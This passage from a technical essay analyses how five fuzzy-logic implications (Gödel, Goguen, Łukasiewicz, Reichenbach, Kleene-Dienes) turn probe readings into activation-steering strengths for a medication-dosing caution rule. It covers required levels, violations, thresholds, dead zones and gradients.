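- Steer by violation. Push in proportion to how far the rule is from being fully true, which is 1 − I(a, c).
- Follow the gradient. Push in proportion to how fast the rule's truth degree rises as caution rises.

The gradient approach comes from training networks on rules and depends on the slopes of the five formulas. The required level and the violation can be calculated with algebra alone. Their values below follow from the definitions of the implications, not from an experiment on a language model.

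### The required level

Before steering to a level, an operator has to decide how true the rule must be. Fuzzy logic programming, in which programs consist of rules about partly true statements, attaches a number to each rule for this purpose. Kettmann, Strass and colleagues (2026), in *Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory*, call it the rule's weight, and count a rule as satisfied when its truth degree is at least that weight. With r for the rule weight, the required level is

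inf{c : I(a, c) ≥ r}

which is the smallest caution reading that brings the rule up to r at the current dose reading. Each implication gives a different formula:

- Gödel: the rule is true enough if c ≥ a, which makes it fully true, or if c ≥ r. The easier of the two is enough, so the level is min(a, r).
- Goguen: while c is below a, the truth degree is c/a. Setting c/a ≥ r gives ar.
- Łukasiewicz: 1 − a + c ≥ r gives c ≥ a + r − 1. Caution can't be negative, so the level is max(0, a + r − 1).
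- Reichenbach: 1 − a(1 − c) ≥ r gives c ≥ 1 − (1 − r)/a. This is above zero only when a exceeds 1 − r, and the level is 0 otherwise.
- Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − a, c) ≥ r holds with no caution at all if a is at most 1 − r. Above that point only c can satisfy it, so the level jumps to r.

With a rule weight of 0.9, the required levels are as follows.

| Implication | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
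|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Goguen | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reichenbach | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The choice of implication hardly matters for a text that is plainly about doses, since all five levels lie between 0.8 and 0.9, but it matters a great deal for weak and middling readings. At a = 0.2, which might be the reading for a travel article that mentions packing aspirin, Kleene-Dienes requires nine times as much caution as Łukasiewicz.

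The R-implications (Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz) never require a caution level higher than the dosing-content reading. Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes require no caution for dosing readings up to 1 − r, but a lot of caution soon above that point. This fits the role of these two as certainty rules, which keep full caution as the target.

The difference is clearest at r = 1, where the rule has to be fully true. All three R-implications then require c = a. Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes require c = 1 at every dose reading above zero, so a recipe with a dose reading of 0.001 would need a fully cautious answer.

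Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes are also very sensitive to small changes in a high rule weight, which would surprise an operator who uses 0.9 and 0.99 interchangeably to mean "nearly always". At a = 0.05, both require no caution when r = 0.9. Raising r to 0.99 increases the required level to 0.8 under Reichenbach and 0.99 under Kleene-Dienes, while the R-implications give levels between 0.04 and 0.05.

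### Residuation as inference

For the three R-implications, the required level is the matching t-norm applied to a and r. The reason is a property called residuation, which links a t-norm T to its R-implication I:

T(a, r) ≤ c exactly when r ≤ I(a, c)

Peñaloza Nyssen proves that every continuous t-norm has exactly one such partner. The equivalence follows from the definition of I(a, c) as the largest z for which T(a, z) ≤ c. If T(a, r) ≤ c, then r is one of those values of z, so r ≤ I(a, c). Conversely, if r ≤ I(a, c), then T(a, r) ≤ T(a, I(a, c)) ≤ c, because a t-norm never falls when an input rises. Continuity is needed to ensure that a largest z exists.

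Logic programmers use the equivalence to draw conclusions. *Fuzzy Linguistic Logic Programming and its Applications* (2009) presents it as a many-valued version of modus ponens: if the condition is true at least to degree b and the rule at least to degree r, then the conclusion is true at least to degree T(b, r). A logic program takes the rule as given and infers this lower bound. In steering, the rule isn't true enough yet, so the system has to raise c to T(b, r) to make the rule true to degree r.

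The inference is safe only if the t-norm and the implication match, forming what Kettmann, Heyninck and Strass (2025) call an adjoint pair in *Approximation Fixpoint Theory as a Unifying Framework for Fuzzy Logic Programming Semantics*. In the earlier example, a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, so the rule is true to degree 0.9 under Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, which is the actual level of caution. The minimum gives 0.6, which is too high. A system that evaluated rules with Łukasiewicz but computed required levels with the minimum would keep steering after its rule was satisfied.

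Residuation also makes the rule weight easy to interpret. Kettmann, Strass and colleagues note that a rule with weight r and condition a behaves like a fully weighted rule with condition T(r, a). At r = 0.9, the Gödel t-norm caps the dose reading at 0.9, the Goguen t-norm reduces it by 10%, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm subtracts 0.1.

No t-norm gives the required level for the Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes implications, because at r = 1 a t-norm returns a, while the required level for these two is 1 for any a above zero. *Modus Ponens Generating Function in the Class of ∧-valuations of Plausibility* (Batyrshin, 1994) defines inference for S-implications such as these directly as the required level, the smallest conclusion that keeps the implication at or above the rule's value.

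An example from Batyrshin also bears on the choice between the R-implications. One rule has weight 0.9 and a condition of 0.3, and another has weight 0.6 and a condition of 0.4. With the product, the first conclusion is higher, 0.27 to 0.24. If the 0.3 becomes 0.2, the order of the four inputs stays the same, but the first conclusion falls to 0.18 and is now the lower one. With the minimum, the first conclusion is lower in both cases. That favours Gödel when only the order of the readings can be trusted, which may well be true of probe readings. But the minimum stops increasing once the condition exceeds the rule weight, so with a weight of 0.6, conditions of 0.8 and 1 both give 0.6.

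### From a required level to a push

A required level is a target for the caution reading, and the system still needs the α that reaches it. If caution comes from a logistic probe with direction w, and the steering vector is the same direction scaled to length 1, the answer is exact. Adding α times that vector raises the probe's raw score by α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Let c* be the required level, and let logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) be the raw score that corresponds to a reading of x. Then

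α = max(0, (logit(c*) − logit(c)) / ‖w‖)

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* as the smallest strength that brings a probe up to a chosen probability. If the reading already meets the target, the strength is zero. If the steering vector v differs from the probe's direction, as a difference of means can, w·v replaces ‖w‖, provided w·v is positive. If the reading is just the projection of the activations onto a unit vector, the strength is the target minus the current value. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) proves that no smaller change to the activations would reach the target.

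In the travel article example, a = 0.2 and r = 0.9. If c = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, the Łukasiewicz implication requires no steering, because the answer is already at the required level. The steering strength is about 1.4 under Goguen, 1.6 under Gödel, 4.4 under Reichenbach and 8.8 under Kleene-Dienes.

The logit grows without limit as its input approaches 1, so no finite strength can reach a required level of exactly 1. Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes therefore don't work at r = 1 with a logistic caution probe, unless a cap on α sets the strength instead of the rule. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to that limit, using the same formula to push probe readings for four concepts up to 0.9999 or down to 0.0001, with a separate adjustment at each layer. The readings reached the target region every time, and between 17% and 46% of the layer-and-prompt pairs were already there and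 needed no push. The median strength was between about 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the concept and direction, but the largest was 249.

These results show that the formula controls the probe reading, which its derivation nearly guarantees. Whether the text changes accordingly has to be tested, as Gao and colleagues also point out. They compared two methods of finding the direction under the same strength formula, with a language model judging the outputs on neutral film prompts. Their own method gave stronger sentiment control than the alternative. So meeting a required level on a caution probe doesn't determine how cautious the answer will sound.

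Zhang and colleagues tested generated text directly. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their set, one version of their method roughly halved the toxicity of a chat model's answers, from 0.181 to 0.088, while adding a vector at a fixed strength reduced it to 0.162. On the base model, which had no chat training, the same version reduced toxicity only from 0.415 to 0.396. Their method and the fixed-strength method used different vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of computing a strength for each input.

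Steering can also reach the same reading in several ways. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured a concept by the angle between the activation vector and the concept's direction, and solved for the strength that gave every token the same angle. They then varied the length of the steered vector at a fixed angle. At high strengths, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, which rises when steering damages the model) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the concept's effect. A required level sets how much of the behaviour to aim for, but doesn't determine other choices such as the vector's length.

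In *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge*, Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related problem. They looked for the smallest change to a network's output values that gives a logical formula a chosen truth degree. For a Gödel implication that must be fully true, that change raises c to max(a, c), which agrees with the required level at r = 1. For Goguen, the published formula divides the target by a where it should multiply. With a = 0.5 and a target of 0.9, division would put c at 1.8, above the maximum truth degree of 1.

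Their method differs from steering to a required level in two ways that could cause trouble if it were borrowed unchanged. First, it makes the truth degree equal to the target rather than at least the target, so it can make a rule less true. Second, it may change a. Suppose a Kleene-Dienes rule has a dose reading of a = 0.8, a caution reading of c = 0.1 and a target of 0.9. Raising caution to 0.9 is a change of 0.8, but lowering the dose reading to 0.1 is a change of only 0.7. The smallest correction is therefore to lower the dose reading, which would leave the answer as blunt as before and alter the activations so that the text no longer registers as being about doses. A steering system should change only c.

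### Steering by violation

The violation is one minus the truth degree of the rule. For the five implications it comes to:

- Gödel: 1 − c when a exceeds c, otherwise 0
- Goguen: 1 − c/a when a exceeds c, otherwise 0
- Łukasiewicz: max(0, a − c)
- Reichenbach: a(1 − c)
- Kleene-Dienes: min(a, 1 − c)

The system multiplies the violation by a maximum strength to get α. These are the violations for an answer with a caution reading of 0.1.

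| Implication | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Goguen | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reichenbach | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The numbers are the same as in the table of required levels, but Gödel and Kleene-Dienes have swapped places, as have Goguen and Reichenbach. Łukasiewicz is unchanged. The swap follows from how the two families are defined. An S-implication can be written as 1 − T(a, 1 − c), so its violation is T(a, 1 − c). The required level of the matching R-implication is T(a, r), the same expression with r in place of 1 − c. Similar algebra turns the violation of an R-implication into the required level of the matching S-implication. The numbers match because r is 0.9 in the table of required levels and 1 − c is 0.9 here.

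Which implication gives the gentlest steering therefore depends on the conversion. At a dose reading of 0.2, the Gödel implication gives some of the mildest steering when the system steers to the required level, but the harshest when it steers by violation. A specification that names only the implication is incomplete, just as one that says only "product implication" is.

The contrast is greatest when c = 0. This case matters in practice because a system without a caution probe has to use a constant for c, and zero is the obvious choice. The violation then depends only on the dose reading and acts as a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the steering strength. The Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes implications all reduce to the same gate, a, so the choice among them makes no difference under this conversion when there is no behaviour reading.

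Gödel and Goguen give a gate of 1 for every dose reading above zero. A logistic probe never outputs zero, so these two would steer every text at full strength, even a gardening text with a reading of 0.001. Adding a rule weight r doesn't help much. If the system steers in proportion to max(0, r − I(a, c)), the amount by which the implication's value falls below r, then at r = 0.9 Gödel and Goguen still give 0.9 for every non-zero reading, whereas the other three give max(0, a − 0.1).

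Steering by violation has another weakness, which affects all five formulas when the system keeps re-measuring caution as it writes. The push shrinks as the answer becomes more cautious, so it tends to fade before the answer is cautious enough. For example, suppose a = 0.8, the unsteered caution reading is 0.1, and the push adds 0.8 times the violation to that reading. Under Łukasiewicz, the violation is 0.7 at first, and a single push takes caution to 0.66. The violation is then only 0.14, so the next push is weaker and caution drops. After some swings, caution settles at about 0.41, roughly half of what full truth requires. Doubling the maximum strength would raise the balance point to only 0.53, and the swings would grow instead of dying out.

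Engineers call this the steady-state error of a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that several common steering methods are proportional controllers. In a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, they found that the error shrank from layer to layer under proportional steering but levelled off above zero. When they added an integral term, which accumulates past errors, the error first overshot and then came close to zero. Their error is the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts, tracked through the layers, so the result applies to a rule's violation only by analogy.

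In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a model that controls a robot arm. At each time step, they computed the strength from c* − c, the gap between a target and the measured value of a concept such as the arm's height. This is closer to steering by a rule, because the gap equals the Łukasiewicz violation when the target is c* = a and c is below it. Their controller added an integral term to remove persistent bias and a derivative term, based on how fast the error changes, to limit overshoot. They capped the strength at 20 because larger values hurt performance. Task success stayed close to the unsteered 71%, while strong fixed steering cut it to as little as 1.8%. The evidence comes from robot movements, not text, and the targets were set by hand, but it suggests that a system using violations should keep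 a running total of them instead of reacting only to the latest one.

Steering to the required level avoids this problem because it computes the full push needed to reach the target. But it relies on a caution probe that responds to steering in a known way. Setting the strength from the violation requires only a rough reading of caution, or none, but someone has to tune a maximum strength.

### Rules that say something should not happen

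Some rules only suppress a behaviour, such as "The answer should not state a specific dose". Logicians usually write a suppression rule like this as "if A, then false". Its truth degree is I(a, 0), where a now measures how strongly the answer states a dose, and steering has to reduce a.

This is the c = 0 case again, where Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes give the graded value 1 − a. Gödel and Goguen give 0 whenever a > 0, so an answer with a faint hint of a dose breaks the rule as completely as one with a full dosing schedule.

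A suppression rule has a highest allowed reading instead of a required level. For the three graded implications, this limit is 1 − r, so a rule weight of 0.9 allows readings up to 0.1. The version of Zhang and colleagues' formula for removing a concept uses a negative strength, with α of about −7.2 needed to bring a reading of 0.8 down to 0.1 when ‖w‖ = 0.5. Under Gödel and Goguen, the highest allowed reading is 0 for any rule weight above zero. No finite steering strength can bring a logistic probe's reading to 0, so the rule stays wholly false.

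An autoencoder feature can be exactly zero, so it suits an all-or-nothing ban better. But it may be zero only because a more specialised feature absorbed the concept.

With these two implications, double negation also doesn't always restore the original degree. If A has degree 0.2, "not A" has degree 0, so "not not A" has degree 1. Kettmann, Strass and colleagues give Gödel negation as their example of this, and designed their semantics to allow for it.

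An operator who wants a graded ban while using Gödel or Goguen can write the rule as "in every case, not A", with 1 − a as the degree of "not A". All five implications return c when the condition is fully true, so this rule has the truth degree 1 − a under all of them. A specification should state that the rule uses the standard negation instead of the one derived from the Gödel or Goguen implication.

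The same wording handles conditional bans, such as "if the text concerns medication doses, do not state a figure". If b measures how strongly the answer states a figure, the consequent has degree 1 − b, and the highest allowed b is one minus the consequent's required level. At a dose reading of 0.5 and a rule weight of 0.9, the highest allowed b is 0.6 under Łukasiewicz, 0.55 under Goguen, 0.5 under Gödel, 0.2 under Reichenbach and 0.1 under Kleene-Dienes.

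## What happens when a probe reading sits near a threshold?

A probe reading usually changes from token to token as a model writes. In an answer about childhood fever, the dose reading might go 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.48 within one clause, although nothing important in the text has changed. Whether the steering strength also changes depends on the implication and on how the system converts its value into a strength. With some combinations, a tiny change in the reading at a threshold takes the steering strength from zero to nearly its maximum.

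### Jumps and slopes

The table shows the effect of raising the dose reading a by 0.02 in two cases. In the violation columns, a rises from 0.49 to 0.51 with the caution reading fixed at c = 0.5. In the required-level columns, a rises from 0.09 to 0.11 with the rule weight fixed at r = 0.9. The steepest slope is the largest change in the result per unit change in a, for any fixed c or r.

| Implication | Violation | Steepest slope | Required level | Steepest slope |
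|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 → 0.50 | jump of 1 − c | 0.09 → 0.11 | 1 |
| Goguen | 0 → 0.02 | 1/c | 0.081 → 0.099 | r |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 → 0.01 | 1 | 0 → 0.01 | 1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.245 → 0.255 | 1 − c | 0 → 0.09 | 1/(1 − r) |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.49 → 0.50 | 1 | 0 → 0.90 | jump of r |

When a system steers by violation using the Gödel implication, the steering strength jumps from 0 to half its maximum as the dose reading passes the caution reading. Kleene-Dienes also produces a jump when a system steers to the required level. With the caution probe from the earlier travel article example (c = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 0.5), α goes from 0 to 8.8 as the dose reading passes 0.1. Neither jump occurs if the system uses Gödel to steer to the required level or Kleene-Dienes to steer by violation.

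Goguen and Reichenbach can be very steep without jumping. Goguen's violation rises most steeply for blunt answers, the ones the rule is meant to correct. At c = 0.05, moving a from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the violation from 0 to 0.17. The slope of Reichenbach's required level reaches 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, moving a from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the required level from 0 to 0.5.

These slopes are less of a concern if the probe is logistic. Noise in the activations changes the probe's raw score, and the reading a changes by only a(1 − a) per unit of raw score, which is small when a is near 0. Reichenbach's required level is steepest at a = 1 − r, where a(1 − a) equals r(1 − r), so its slope with respect to the raw score is never more than r. The same calculation gives a limit of 1 − c for the slope of Goguen's violation. However, no continuous rescaling can remove a jump.

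### Why Łukasiewicz is a special case

The Łukasiewicz implication has a slope of at most 1 under both conversions. A theorem shows that it is also, in a sense, the only continuous implication with two other convenient properties.

A fuzzy implication I satisfies the exchange principle if I(a, I(b, c)) = I(b, I(a, c)). For example, if a is the degree to which a text concerns doses, b the degree to which it addresses a patient, and c the degree of caution, then "if it concerns doses, then if it addresses a patient, be cautious" has the same truth degree with the two conditions swapped. The implication satisfies the ordering property if the rule "if it concerns doses, be cautious" is fully true exactly when a ≤ c.

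Baczyński and Jayaram (2008), in *(S, N)- and R-implications*, give the exact statement. A function I from pairs of numbers in [0, 1] to [0, 1] is continuous and has both properties if and only if

I(a, c) = φ⁻¹(min(1, 1 − φ(a) + φ(c)))

for some φ that maps [0, 1] onto itself and is continuous and strictly increasing. There is only one such φ for each I. In other words, one rescales both readings, applies Łukasiewicz, and undoes the rescaling. *What the Łukasiewicz Axioms Mean* (2020) gives the same formula.

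The theorem is usually named after Smets and Magrez (1987), although Baczyński and Jayaram point out that Trillas and Valverde had a similar result two years earlier. Smets and Magrez also assumed that the implication I never falls as c rises. A series of later refinements, which includes *Residual implications revisited. Notes on the Smets-Magrez theorem*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

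To sketch the proof, let N(x) = I(x, 0), the implication's own version of "not". Setting c = 0 in the exchange principle gives I(a, N(b)) = I(b, N(a)), so by the ordering property a ≤ N(b) exactly when b ≤ N(a). Since N is also continuous, N(N(a)) = a for every degree a. The rule can then be read as "not A, or C" for some continuous "or". The ordering property makes "not A, or A" fully true at every degree, and the only continuous versions of "or" that allow this are rescalings of min(1, x + y). Kleene-Dienes uses the maximum and Reichenbach uses x + y − xy, which are not such rescalings, so both fell short of full truth in the earlier example with two equal readings.

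A table in Grabowski (2018) confirms that all five implications satisfy the exchange principle, so each of the other four must lack continuity or the ordering property. Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes are continuous but lack the ordering property. Gödel and Goguen have the ordering property but aren't continuous. Goguen is discontinuous only where both readings are 0. Near that point, lowering a from 0.002 to 0.001 while c stays at 0.001 raises the rule's truth value from 0.5 to 1.

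A continuous implication can still respond sharply to a small change in a probe reading. In *A Note on One Less Known Class of Generated Residual Implications*, Havlena and Hliněná (2016) started from a version of "and" based on people's ratings of combined statements, and derived an implication whose violation is √((1 − c)² − (1 − a)²) when a exceeds c. This implication is Łukasiewicz rescaled by φ(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². At c = 0.5, moving a from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the violation from 0 to about 0.1, ten times as much as under plain Łukasiewicz. The slope of the violation grows without limit as a falls toward c.

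If the violation must also never change faster than the dose reading, only the plain formula remains. For a smooth φ, the violation's slope is φ′(a)/φ′(I(a, c)), which can't exceed 1. As c approaches a, I(a, c) approaches 1, so φ′(a) can't exceed φ′(1) for any a. At a = 1, I(a, c) equals c, so φ′(1) can't exceed φ′(c) for any c. The derivative is therefore constant, which leaves φ(x) = x.

This is a good argument for the Łukasiewicz implication when a system steers by violation and the rule is gradual. It is weaker in other cases. A certainty rule omits the ordering property by design because it keeps full caution as the target, and a rule with a single condition does not need the exchange principle. A system that steers to the required level can also use the Gödel implication without any jump.

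### Dead zones

At r = 0.9, Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes require no caution until the dose reading exceeds 0.1. Engineers call such a range, where the input changes but the output stays at zero, a dead zone. It is useful here because gardening texts with readings of 0.02 or 0.07 are not steered, and noise in those readings has no effect. Gödel and Goguen require some caution at every reading above 0.

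Any caution already in the answer also raises the dose reading at which steering starts. If c = 0.1 and r = 0.9, steering to the required level starts when a exceeds 0.2 under Łukasiewicz, about 0.11 under Goguen and Reichenbach, and 0.1 under Gödel and Kleene-Dienes. If a system steers by violation instead, the three R-implications (Łukasiewicz, Goguen and Gödel) give no push while a ≤ c. Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes give a push at any dose reading above 0 unless the answer is fully cautious.

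The width of the dead zone is 1 − r, so r determines both how strict the rule is and how much noise it filters out. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the dead zone from 0.1 to 0.01, and readings from a noisy probe would often cross a zone that narrow. An operator who wants both a strict rule and a wide dead zone can set a separate floor, for example by replacing a with max(0, (a − 0.1)/0.9) before applying the rule.

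A dead zone for low readings doesn't help when an unusual text gets a high reading by mistake. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) add a second check for this in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. Their method, COBRAS, measures how close a prompt's activation lies to the examples used to build the steering, and weakens or disables steering for prompts far from all of them. They found that several strong methods without such a check improved truthfulness but substantially reduced performance on general knowledge and arithmetic, while COBRAS largely preserved both. COBRAS computes the check from the last token of the prompt, so the result stays fixed throughout the answer.

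### When a reading hovers at a cut-off

If a reading hovers around a jump, the steering switches on and off from token to token, but the evidence suggests that this doesn't ruin the text. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, switched steering on or off at random for each token. With half the tokens steered, an 8-billion-parameter model kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering every token. Inducing fear or sadness required steering more tokens, with over 75% of the effect reached when 70% were steered. In a 2-billion-parameter model, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, so intermittent steering did less damage than constant steering. The experiments included corrections that limit this damage, such as restoring the length of the activation vector. The main drawback of switching may be that it makes steering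 less predictable, since two nearly identical answers can be steered differently.

Feedback can also cause switching when the dose reading is steady. In the earlier example of steering by violation, the dose reading a is 0.8, the unsteered caution reading is 0.1 and the push adds 0.8 times the violation. Caution eventually settled under Łukasiewicz, but under Gödel the first push takes it to 0.82. That is just above the dose reading, so the violation drops to 0, the push stops and caution falls back to 0.1. The cycle then repeats indefinitely. A small change to the multiplier can prevent this. At 0.7, the first push takes caution only to 0.73, and caution eventually settles at about 0.47.

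The obvious remedy is to smooth the reading over several tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared a gate that uses only the current token with one that also uses a moving average over roughly the last five. Both gates measure how well the activations match the wanted behaviour, so they correspond to a threshold on c, not on a. The moving average keeps a persistent error at full size but shrinks an error that alternates in sign at every token to a ninth of its size. The average had a fairly small weight in the gate, so the gate's total response to an alternating error was only about 15% below its response to a persistent one.

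In a test of variants of the second gate, using only the current token worked better than using only the average, and using both worked best. Eshraghi and colleagues also derived conditions under which the feedback loop is stable. The correction based on the current token must not be so strong that it reverses the sign of the error, and the weight on the average must stay below a limit that rises with the length of the memory. The proof assumes that alignment responds linearly to steering, which is only approximately true in real models.

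Smoothing delays the response of a rule with a jump. With the same moving average, a dose reading that goes from 0 to 1 takes four tokens to pass 0.5 and eleven to pass 0.9, and by then the model may have finished stating the dose. Smoothing also doesn't stop the switching if the reading is centred on the cut-off. Readings that alternate between 0.49 and 0.51 become averages that alternate between about 0.499 and 0.501, which still cross 0.5 at every token.

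Separate on and off thresholds do solve this problem. A thermostat works this way, and a dosing rule could start steering when the reading rises above 0.55 and stop only when it falls below 0.45. Readings between 0.49 and 0.51 would then leave the steering unchanged. The gap has to be wider than the usual variation between tokens, which an operator can measure on ordinary text. With two thresholds, a reading of 0.5 no longer determines the steering strength by itself, so anyone checking the records also needs to know whether steering was already on. *Right Token, Right Time* tested memory but not separate thresholds, so the case for using them in steering rests on this reasoning and on their use in other control systems.

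Another option is to replace the jump with a ramp. COBRAS also scales its push by 1/(1 + e^(2κx)), where x measures how well the activation already matches the wanted behaviour. This factor falls fastest at x = 0, at a rate of κ/2, so a large κ approaches a hard cut-off and a small one gives a gradual change. *GAPS* (2026) instead steers each component of the activation vector separately, and only when its value looks more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one. The components probably switch at different points, so the total push would change in small steps.

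### The case for a hard cut-off

Despite these problems, a hard cut-off has advantages. "If the dose reading is above 0.5, steer at strength 4" is a complete specification that a pharmacist could read. A tester has to examine the model only with and without steering, and can count how many dosing texts fall below the cut-off and how many other texts fall above it. Under Łukasiewicz, the strength varies continuously with the readings, so the tester has to check the model's behaviour over a range of strengths. Existing systems such as CAST, a conditional steering method, also use a hard cut-off.

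A hard cut-off can also perform well. The one in *Right Token, Right Time* has one number to tune, the threshold. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the memory gate outperformed it most clearly when only a small share of tokens could be steered, and that the gap narrowed as the share grew. When a 2-billion-parameter model followed ordinary instructions with half its tokens steered away from toxicity, perplexity was 24.5 with the hard cut-off and 23.9 with the memory gate. It was 23.0 without steering, 30.2 with random switching and 41.2 with steering at every token. They tuned the threshold with steering turned on, because steering changes the later readings that the gate responds to. An operator who sets a cut-off using unsteered text could therefore get more or less steering than intended.

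The problems a hard cut-off causes depend mainly on how many readings fall near it. If nearly all texts score below 0.2 or above 0.8, a cut-off at 0.5 rarely causes switching, and moving it to 0.4 changes little. If many texts score between 0.4 and 0.6, the exact position matters a great deal. It can also be hard to choose, as with the earlier medical probe, whose best cut-off varied widely with writing style. A histogram of readings from the texts the system will handle is therefore worth making before choosing between a cut-off and a graded rule.

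## What do the gradients of each implication do?

A violated dosing rule can be repaired by making the answer more cautious or by making the text register less strongly as being about doses. The implication's gradient determines the mix of these two changes, because it measures how fast the rule's truth degree rises as the caution reading c rises and as the dose reading a falls. The gradient matters whenever a system follows it to choose a steering strength or someone trains a network to obey rules.

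### Training and steering by gradient

To train a network on a rule, one computes the rule's truth degree on many examples and adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Steering by gradient adjusts the activation vector h instead:

h ← h + η(∂I/∂c · ∇c + ∂I/∂a · ∇a)

Here ∇c is the gradient of the caution reading, which points in the direction in activation space that raises the reading fastest. Similarly, ∇a is the gradient of the dose reading, and η sets the step size. Since ∂I/∂a is never positive, the second term can only push the activations away from the dosing concept.

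Steering along a classifier's gradient can work. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise conversational tones and debate styles from activations, then moved the activations along its gradient, towards the styles they wanted and away from those they didn't. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, one gradient step produced the target styles more strongly than adding a difference of means did. They measured this mainly with a second classifier on the final layer's activations. A language model that judged the outputs agreed with that classifier in only 10 of the 15 comparisons with the largest differences. Several small steps improved the steering smoothly, but several large ones could damage the text.

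With a logistic caution probe, ∇c equals c(1 − c)w, where w is the probe's direction. The factor c(1 − c) is 0.25 at c = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at c = 0.01, so a very blunt answer would get about a twenty-fifth as much push as a half-cautious one. Oozeer and colleagues avoid this by taking the gradient of the classifier's raw scores.

Choosing the steering direction is harder. For a linear probe, the gradient always points along w. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering in any of the models tested. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven directions, including the gradient of a probe's score, to make a model answer more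 questions correctly. None had a consistent effect, though the tests were small. It therefore seems sensible to take only the strength from the implication, as α = η · ∂I/∂c, and to choose the steering vector separately.

### The two slopes of each implication

Van Krieken and colleagues derive both slopes for all five implications in their analysis of fuzzy operators. They reverse the sign of the slope in a, so a positive number means that lowering a makes the rule truer. The last two columns of the table give the slope in c, then the reversed slope in a.

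| Implication | Slope in c | Reversed slope in a | a = 0.8, c = 0.1 | a = 0.1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Goguen | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1.25 and 0.16 | 10 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reichenbach | a | 1 − c | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 1 |
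| Kleene-Dienes | 1 if a + c > 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if a + c < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

On the boundaries themselves, some of these slopes are undefined, and software has to pick a value.

*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) describes a software library for training networks on fuzzy rules and lists three gradient faults to look for. A gradient is single-passing if only one input has a non-zero slope, vanishing if the slopes are close to zero over a relevant range, and exploding if they grow without limit. All three occur among the five implications.

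The gradient of the Gödel implication never adjusts the antecedent a. Lowering a to the level of the consequent c would make the rule fully true, but the truth degree stays flat until a reaches c and then jumps, so the slope before the jump is zero. The slope with respect to c is 1 even at a = 0.1 and c = 0, so the gradient adds caution at full strength to a text that is almost certainly not about doses. Rinaldi and Serafini include the Gödel implication in a preset intended for debugging and evaluation, not learning.

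Kleene-Dienes also moves only one side, but which side depends on the readings. It raises whichever of "not about doses" and "cautious" is already truer. At a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, these have degrees 0.2 and 0.1, so the gradient lowers the dose reading and leaves the blunt answer as it is. At c = 0.21, it would raise the caution reading and leave the dose reading unchanged. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) gives a more favourable account of such gradients in formulas built from minimum and maximum. If a formula is false, each step moves a single variable towards its decision threshold until that variable's truth value flips, so gradient ascent acts as a search that changes one yes-or-no value at a time. That is reasonable for a logic puzzle, but a steering strength needs to change more gradually.

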